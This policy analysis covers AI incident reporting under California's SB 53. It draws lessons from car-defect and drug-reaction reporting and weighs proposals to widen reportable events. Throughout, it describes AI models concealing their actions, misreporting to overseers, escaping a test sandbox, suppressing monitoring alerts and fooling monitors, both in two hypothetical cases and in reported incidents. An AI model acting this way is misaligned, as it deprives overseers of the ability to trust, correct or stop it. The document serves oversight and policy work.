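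A Wisconsin state trooper found the pattern in NHTSA's own data. After a fatal crash, he searched the agency's website and found five complaints about Cobalts turning off while people were driving them. He connected the ignition switch to the failure of the air bags. GM gave his report to NHTSA in June 2007, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it recorded the connection.

That November an agency panel considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal attributed 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes to the possible defect. The panel declined, partly because its members misunderstood when the air bags should inflate. An investigator had also calculated that the rate of air bag complaints was similar to the rate for comparable cars. The panel asked for continued monitoring, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the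 task.

From 2003 until the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles. Many concerned other faults, and only 72 mentioned an injury. In the last year or so of that period, when staff had to record why they set complaints aside, NHTSA received 926 complaints and the first screener forwarded 27 to specialists. Eleven of those 27 alleged that front air bags had failed to inflate, and the specialists set them aside too.

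The Cobalt case is evidence that the public is not to blame for everything a portal misses. The owners knew what had happened to them, and some correctly identified the cause, but NHTSA spread their complaints about one defect across categories for engines, lights, steering and air bags. Reports of misalignment could easily be scattered in the same way. If a model tends to hide its failures, one user might report a billing dispute, another a lost file and a third a wrong medicine schedule.

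Reports from manufacturers didn't solve the problem. One company left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission, although agency staff had asked about inconsistencies years earlier. According to agency staff, some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting under the fire category. The head of the defects office told auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system". California also relies on a developer's honesty when the developer decides that its model's deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

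### How many drug reactions go unreported

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected harm from medicines and medical devices. Health workers and patients can report drug reactions voluntarily. Researchers can measure how many reactions such systems miss by monitoring a group of patients closely and checking which of their reactions reached the authorities.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. These estimates cover many national systems and don't measure the FDA's specifically, but they leave little reason to expect that voluntary reporting captures most of what happens.

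Even a conspicuous illness can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction that makes large areas of skin detach. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found that only 4% of 674 episodes had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

A monitoring system can identify important new hazards even when most drug reactions go unreported, according to a 2004 written answer in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament. The answer cited an estimate that general practitioners reported 30% to 50% of serious reactions that the drug's label did not mention. Doctors apparently made more effort to report reactions that were both serious and unexpected.

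How much a few reports can show also depends on the type of event. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, consider voluntary reports the best source for rare, serious events for which drugs are very often the cause, such as one dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A few reports of such an event are informative because it has few other explanations. The same applies to an agent that leaves notes for its successors on a stranger's website. A few reports of a chatbot giving a false account of its actions prove little because ordinary error is so common, just as a few reports of headaches prove little about a drug.

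### Why pilots report near misses

Pilots can file confidential reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Bommasani and colleagues note that aviation reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement, so that people can volunteer safety problems without fear of punishment. They suggest that voluntary systems may work better when reporters and regulators share an interest in preventing the harm, or when the law gives reporters some protection.

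Pilots are on board the aircraft that nearly crash, and they are trained to recognise a near miss. An AI user often has neither advantage. The nearest equivalent of the pilot is the person who runs an AI agent on a company's systems. She would see that it had ignored an instruction and might recognise the danger, but she might also have given it more access than her employer allowed. Confidentiality and limited immunity could persuade her to report, but SB 53 offers her no immunity for her own mistakes.

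### The proportional reporting ratio

Officials need a way to tell from the reports whether one product is unusual. Raw counts are a poor guide because some products have far more users than others. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, gives the example of two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports of reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, but the difference might only reflect the larger number of people taking paracetamol.

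Drug regulators usually don't know how many people have taken each drug, so analysts compare the mix of problems reported for each one instead. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that concern the same problem. A ratio of 1 means the problem makes up the same share of reports for that drug as for the rest.

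Suppose an AI portal has received 6,000 reports. Each report names a model, and the sender has ticked a box if the model "concealed its actions". All the numbers here are invented.

| | Concealed its actions | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | *a* = 24 | *b* = 376 | 400 |
| All other models | *c* = 112 | *d* = 5,488 | 5,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]. The share is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%, for Model A and 112 ÷ 5,600, or 2%, for the others, so the ratio is 3.

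A ratio of 3 could arise by chance, so analysts also set a minimum number of reports and use a chi-square test to measure how far the counts depart from what they would expect if model and complaint type were unrelated. Cutroneo and colleagues give the usual thresholds as a ratio of at least 2, a chi-square statistic of at least 4, and at least three reports. Model A's chi-square of about 25 easily passes. A little-used model with 3 concealment reports out of 50 would also have a ratio of 3, but its chi-square would be only about 2, so an analyst would wait for more reports.

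The ratio measures what people report, so passing the thresholds doesn't mean that Model A conceals its actions three times as often as other models. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that the ratio can't establish the size of a risk or its cause, and that experts must then read the individual reports. They consider the written narratives essential to this review. For an AI portal, experts would need to read transcripts.

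#### Publicity

Suppose a newspaper reports that Model A hides its mistakes, and 40 more users then recognise the behaviour in their own conversations and report it. Model A's concealment reports rise from 24 out of 400 to 64 out of 440, and its ratio rises from 3 to about 7.3, even though the model hasn't changed.

Publicity can also hide a signal. If the newspaper instead reports that Model A flatters its users, and 800 of them complain about flattery, the 24 concealment reports become 2% of 1,200 reports. The ratio falls to 1, so Model A looks ordinary.

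Drug analysts call the first of these effects the notoriety effect. Another is the Weber effect, in which reports rise just after a drug's launch and then decline, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. The Weber effect could be a problem for AI, because companies replace their models every few months and officials would often compare a new model with older ones. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which examined German data, concluded that it was impossible to determine how much each influence, including media attention, contributed to the number of reports.

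#### Uneven numbers of users

The ratio removes the simplest effect of popularity, because doubling a model's users should double both its concealment reports and its other reports. But comparing models this way works only if their users are alike. If programmers favour Model A and can check what it did against their own files, they will catch more concealment than people who use other models to write letters. Model A could then have a higher ratio even if it conceals no more than the others.

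A very popular model can also distort the comparison group. Suppose Model B conceals its actions more often than Model A and adds 1,000 reports to the "other models" row, 350 of them about concealment. The others' share rises from 2% to 7%, and Model A's ratio falls from 3 to about 0.86. Analysts call this masking. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* had to deal with masking because one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3% of its comparison pool. It cites the finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. An AI portal would probably have a small database, a few dominant products and few reports of concealment, so masking would be a greater danger.

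Even with perfect data, the ratio could only show which models conceal more than others, because it compares models with one another. If every developer's training methods produced the same tendency to conceal, every model would have a ratio of about 1, and the method would not detect the problem.

### How many reports to expect

A simple multiplication shows why a portal might receive almost nothing about a fairly common behaviour:

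Expected reports = uses × rate of the behaviour × chance that someone recognises it × chance that this person reports it.

The table applies this to four invented cases, each covering one month.

| | Ordinary month | After a news story | More skilful successor | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million | 5 million |
| Rate of concealment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
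| Episodes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Chance that an outsider recognises it | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Chance that this person reports it | 5% | 20% | 5% | None to report |
| Expected reports | 2 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

In the ordinary month, the model conceals its actions 2,000 times, 40 people recognise it, and two of them write to the portal. The 5% reporting rate is close to the rate studies have found for drug reactions. The 2% recognition rate is a guess, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure.

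The news story multiplies the number of reports by 12 although the model behaves as before. The successor conceals its actions twice as often but more skilfully, so the number of reports halves. An official who relied on the count would worry about the wrong month and might conclude that the new model is safer. This problem is peculiar to deception, because a model becomes harder to catch as it gets better at deceiving people, while drug reactions become easier to notice as they get more severe.

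Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of reports in an AI incident database depends on how often each use causes harm, how much people use the AI, and how likely someone is to observe and report the harm. Officials could therefore calculate the rate of misaligned behaviour from the number of reports if they also knew the amount of use and the chance that someone observes and reports the behaviour. Developers know how much people use their models and could supply that number. Researchers could estimate the chance of recognition by giving volunteers, who have consented in advance, an assistant that sometimes conceals its actions, and counting how many notice.

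A product that showed users a plain log of what an agent had done might raise recognition from 2% to 20%, and the expected reports in the ordinary month from 2 to 20. A reporting button inside the product might raise the share of recognised incidents that users report. Neither change would produce a report about the internal model, because no outsider would see its log.

### What a useful portal would ask for

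The four items that California requires don't include the model or a category of behaviour, so officials could not use them to calculate a proportional reporting ratio.

The most important addition to the form is the model's identity. Car complaints are useful partly because owners know the make, model and year. A chatbot's user may know only the name of the website, so the form should accept the product's name and the time of the conversation, from which the developer could work out the version. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft template for incidents involving high-risk AI systems already asks for software versions, though that form is for companies. Senders should also be able to answer "unknown" and still submit the report.

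Transcripts and records of what an agent did would matter almost as much. When the auditors examined NHTSA's website in 2015, it didn't let people attach photographs or police reports, though the agency's own screeners considered them valuable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's site accepted up to 25 files. California asks for a short written statement, which is closer to the NHTSA model. Transcripts may contain medical details or a company's secrets, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even from anonymised data. A portal would need to store transcripts securely and let people remove passages unrelated to the event.

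Categories should describe what a person saw and leave its cause to investigators. NHTSA's form offered 18 types of car part without defining them, and most users probably chose wrongly. An AI form could offer choices such as "it said it had done something it had not done", "it did something I had told it not to do" and "it deleted or changed a record". A user could tick any of these without knowing what a critical safety incident is. The categories would also let officials count concealment separately from ordinary errors, though they would have to accept some mistaken reports. The risk that useful reports will be lost among the rest is a better argument against *requiring* companies to report every false statement than against sorting reports the public sends voluntarily.

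None of this helps without staff. If a screener forwarded 10% of complaints and chose no better than at random, there would be an 81% chance that no specialist read either of the concealment reports from the ordinary month. NHTSA had 13 people collecting and analysing data before investigations began, and the auditors found that three of those assigned to air bags had no training in them. A follow-up report (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. The two people proposed for Cal OES could run the calculations above in an afternoon, but reading several thousand transcripts, recognising deception in them and questioning developers would take a larger team with experience of how models behave.

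Officials could also publish reports so that other people can look for patterns. The Wisconsin trooper found the Cobalt complaints because NHTSA had published them. SB 53 exempts the public's reports from records requests, so a researcher who suspected a model of hiding its actions could not search California's portal for similar reports.

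## Proposals to make dangerous behaviour reportable before harm

A better form and more staff would not change what companies must report. Apart from some kinds of deception, a developer in California has to report almost nothing its models do until somebody is hurt. Since the attack on Hugging Face, LawAI's lawyers, OpenAI and the state's Governor have each proposed requiring developers to report more, and researchers had already suggested broader definitions of an incident.

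Two hypothetical cases show how the proposals differ. In the first, "the escape", a company tests an unreleased agent on computers with no internet access. The agent finds a flaw, gets online and reads public web pages for an hour before an engineer shuts it down. It does not break into any other systems or cause any damage.

In the other case, the cover-up, a model that the company's engineers use every day leaves some of its actions out of the summaries it writes for its overseers. No one has been harmed, but an engineer compares the summaries with the raw logs and finds that the missing actions are the ones that would have got the model stopped.

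Under SB 53 as it stands, the company would not have to report the escape unless the agent had also deceived the company. It would have to report the agent's cover-up only if the deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### Reporting what changes the picture of risk

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event reveals instead of whether it caused harm. Companies would report the events "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They think good candidates are events that nobody expected, that reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Companies would have to report events involving deception or loss of control, but other events could also qualify.

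This test covers both cases. In the escape, a barrier failed, presumably to the company's surprise. In the cover-up, the deception alone would meet the test, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The weakness of Arnold and Llerena's test is that a company would have to judge what officials don't already know. It might decide that a tenth escape through the same sort of flaw would teach them nothing, although ten escapes are more worrying than one. A manager who had privately expected the model to cheat could argue that the event was no surprise. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give an agency narrow power to refine the categories, partly so it can drop types of event once they are well understood. Their test is probably more useful as an instruction to that agency than as a rule for companies to apply.

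They would also ask for much more detail. After an escape, officials would want to know how hard the barrier was to get through, whether the instructions put the agent under pressure to cheat, whether the company had removed its usual safeguards, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A company could give SB 53's four required items without answering any of these questions. The answers would help officials judge whether the model found a clever way out of a well-built enclosure, which is a warning about the model, or escaped easily from a bad one, which is mainly a warning about the company.

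### OpenAI's proposal to monitor for break-ins

In August 2026 OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

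The word "could" means that nobody would have to suffer a loss first. But the wording covers only monitoring, with no duty to report what the monitoring finds. Monitoring would still help, because a company that isn't watching its models may never discover anything to report, even if the list of reportable incidents were longer.

OpenAI's definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but covers little else. In the escape, the agent bypassed only the company's own controls, so the incident would probably fall outside the definition unless the agent had started probing an outside server. The cover-up would fall outside it because no third party was involved and because the model was in everyday use, not in training or evaluation. An agent that wiped a hospital's records without reading them might not count either, because the definition also requires a threat to confidential information.

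OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security controls. That comes closer to addressing the cover-up, but it would require companies only to prevent such behaviour, and they could still leave failures unreported.

### The Governor's order and the November report

On 18 September Newsom ordered California's Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, one task was to work out how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings.

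Governor Newsom presented an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report recommends expanding safety incident reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* adds that companies would have to disclose loss-of-control events like the attack on Hugging Face.

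How far that goes depends on what counts as losing control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any scenario in which people "temporarily or permanently" no longer control an AI system and its impacts. The escape fits, since nobody controlled the agent for an hour. But the paper also grades such events by severity, from "deviations" through "bounded" cases, which could do great damage but which people can still contain, to "strict" cases. It classes this year's break-ins as bounded. An hour of harmless browsing might be only a deviation, in which case a law that began at the bounded level would not cover it.

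The cover-up is harder to fit into any of these categories, because the engineers could have switched the model off at any time. If the Legislature made loss of control reportable even when no one is injured, but left the deception clause unchanged, the company would still not have to report the cover-up unless it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

#### From 15 days to 48 hours

The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. New York's deadline is 72 hours, the same as that proposed in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* summarises the bill.

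If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified, a 48-hour rule would have made OpenAI's report due on 22 July instead of 4 August. The state would have gained little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July. The shorter deadline would matter more for an event the company would otherwise keep to itself.

Arnold and Llerena put less emphasis on speed. They think only a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and that companies could report many others, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face, later, while they focus on fixing the problem. Where quick reporting would interfere with the fix, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. A brief notice within 48 hours would fit both views.

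#### Contractors, former employees and the public

The report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. This would help the outside testers SB 53 leaves out, who may be the first to see a model deceive its evaluators.

A wider definition of an incident would also help whistleblowers indirectly, because a company that stayed silent would more often be breaking the law. If the definition covered an incident that managers had concealed, an engineer could go to the Attorney General with a simple allegation that the company had missed its reporting deadline.

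Neither the Governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list of recommendations mentions reports from the public. Unless legislators address these reports, Cal OES could continue to leave them unread. According to CalMatters, the recommendations are also limited to catastrophic risk, so they would not cover a chatbot whose flattery leads one user to violence.

Another recommendation would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous system in an emergency. This would make early reports more valuable, because officials can't use that power on a model whose behaviour they haven't heard about.

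### Hazards and near misses

The broadest definitions come from researchers. The AI Incident Database already counts near harm. Dixon and Frase, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, designed a set of components for mandatory reports in 2025 and used "AI incident" to cover near misses.

A near-miss rule is of limited use for misalignment because someone has to identify the accident that nearly happened. The agent that escaped only read web pages, so perhaps no accident was close. The cover-up wasn't about to cause any particular accident either.

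An agent loose on the internet and a model that hides its actions are both hazards, because each could plausibly lead to harm. The problem with this criterion is that almost any software bug also meets it.

SB 1047 would have been a compromise between a hazard rule and a harm rule. Developers would have had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Only listed types of event would have counted, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Both invented cases might have qualified, but the company would still have had to determine that the risk had increased, the same judgement that makes SB 53's deception clause so hard to apply.

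| Trigger | The escape | The cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | No, unless the agent also deceived the developer and catastrophic risk materially increased | Only if catastrophic risk materially increased |
| Arnold and Llerena's test | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's definition of a serious incident | Probably not | No |
| Loss of control, without injury | Probably, if the law includes minor cases | Doubtful |
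| Near miss | Only if a particular harm nearly happened | Probably not |
| Hazard | Yes | Yes |

### Leaving it to the companies

Companies can disclose such events voluntarily. OpenAI says it has created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. A test based on departures would capture both the escape and the cover-up without requiring proof of harm or deception, so it is potentially broader than anything in California's law. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure is the only reason the public knows that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

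But a company can stop disclosing when the news becomes embarrassing. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies publish information about how much research they hand over to AI agents "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". If they disclose misbehaviour in the same way, officials won't be able to compare companies, or to tell whether a company that publishes nothing has well-behaved models or poor monitoring.

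A large developer that promised in its SB 53 framework to disclose every serious departure would be legally bound to do so, but it could still decide how much to promise.

### Objections to a wider duty

#### Trivial reports would bury the serious ones

The scale of AI companies' own monitoring makes this worry reasonable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. If Anthropic had to report every flag and an official spent one minute on each, California would need more than 40 full-time readers for that company alone, while the Governor's budget proposed two positions to run the whole system.

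To limit the number of reports, the law could require them only for events that a person at the company has confirmed. Fifty transcripts a week is 2,600 a year, and many will presumably turn out to be innocent. It could also require only one report per cause. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many as an open problem, but a single report with a count of the repeats would be enough for this purpose. Companies could report serious cases individually and minor ones as a quarterly total.

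Requiring confirmation has a drawback, because a company that reads 50 transcripts will confirm fewer incidents than one that reads 5,000. Anthropic also uses automated filters to help choose which transcripts people read, so a model that fooled the filters could keep people from seeing its behaviour. A confirmation rule therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring. OpenAI's proposal could supply one if legislators extended it to models in everyday use inside the company.

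#### Companies that test hardest would look worst

A company that searches thoroughly for misbehaviour will find more of it. If it must report everything it finds, it will appear more dangerous than a careless competitor, and the reports might later help the state sue it, as OpenAI's disclosures did in November. Other companies may therefore decide it is safer not to search.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and nothing requires the assessment to be thorough, a company gains by skipping it or doing it badly. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that the law doesn't punish those that uncover problems. They also cite METR's argument for periodic reports, which reduce the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

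Legislators could go further and promise that the state won't use a company's report against it, much as aviation regulators do for pilots who report their own mistakes. This would encourage candour, but it might also protect a company whose reckless testing had hurt somebody else. A minimum monitoring duty is probably the better remedy, because it removes the advantage of not looking for dangerous behaviour and doesn't excuse what the company did. Keeping SB 53's exclusion for behaviour that testers deliberately provoke would also help.

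#### Reports would leak secrets

Reports made before harm are more sensitive than reports made after it, because the weakness they describe may still be there. An account of how an agent got out of a sealed test environment could help an intruder get in. It might also reveal to competitors how an unreleased model works.

California already gives incident reports some protection from disclosure by exempting them from public records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Legislature could also extend the need-to-know rule, which now covers only reports on internal use, to incident reports. Companies could keep the most dangerous technical details on their own premises and let officials inspect them there.

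But too much secrecy would defeat part of the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn other companies with the same vulnerability, and they note that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Officials could keep a report confidential until the company has fixed the flaw, then publish what others can learn from it.

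#### Nobody can define "deception"

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so a company could face a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report something that experts can't define. It praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. On this view, the state should first collect evidence under a narrow law, then widen the law once it knows what to look for.

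The argument about vagueness is a good one, and Arnold and Llerena partly agree with it. They think existing laws rely too much on "deception" and "loss of control", which are difficult to prove. But a narrow law can't supply evidence that would come from the events it leaves out.

Legislators could avoid most of the difficulty by listing acts that leave a record, without asking what the model intended. A developer might have to report when a model, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour:

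- gains access to a network, account or computer that its operators had not given it;
- disables, changes or suppresses a log, alert or monitor without permission;
- gives its overseers an account of its actions that the logs contradict, on a matter that affects whether they would let it continue;
- goes on acting after an instruction to stop;
- copies its own weights to another location without permission.

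The escape fits the item on access, and the cover-up fits the item on contradictory accounts. Some honest errors would qualify too, since a confused model can give a false account of what it did. That is acceptable if a report is a short notice that implies no guilt. Arnold and Llerena justify wide categories this way where the duty is light. A fixed list would miss behaviour nobody has thought of yet, so an agency would need the power to add to it.

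#### State offices lack the expertise

Wider reporting would bring Cal OES more reports about model behaviour, which are harder for an emergency office to interpret than reports of injuries. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security matters, and expect the federal government to take the lead on them.

Cal OES has begun hiring. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, now works there. The report identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

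The state can also draw on auditors' expertise. Newsom signed two laws in 2026 that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a registry of AI auditors, though neither law requires companies to use these services. The November report proposes making outside testing mandatory. It also suggests that the state might choose the auditor for each evaluation, because auditors have reason to please the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

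Other governments could help if the law allows it. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the European AI Act permits information sharing with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, and they suggest that American officials also draw on the UK's AI Security Institute. Pistillo and colleagues propose a federal task force to write a common standard for reporting how much research and decision-making companies delegate to AI agents. Regular reports would show officials how much depends on the agents' good behaviour, even in months without an incident.

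#### Washington might override the states

Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies need one national rule because they release the same models everywhere. President Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful challenge could end a reporting system that a state had spent years building.

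An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and there is still no federal reporting duty to replace one. The California Report, as quoted by Government Technology, argued in 2025 that well-made state policies could "maintain critical pathways for federal action". SB 53 allows for federal action by letting Cal OES accept an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI also described state laws as a possible basis for a national standard when it proposed its amendment.

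Inconsistency among the states is a more immediate problem. California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident in the same way. If California alone widens its definition, developers will have to check each event against two definitions. The simplest solution is for developers to report every event that meets the wider definition to all three states. New York and Illinois could also adopt California's new wording, as they adopted its current wording.

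### Where legislation stands

SB 53's original definition was still in force in early December 2026. In September Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session, but CalMatters reported in November that legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. A bill passed in the regular 2027 session would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure.

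Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide what happens to the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick legislation on incident reporting and the shutdown power. Anthropic welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.
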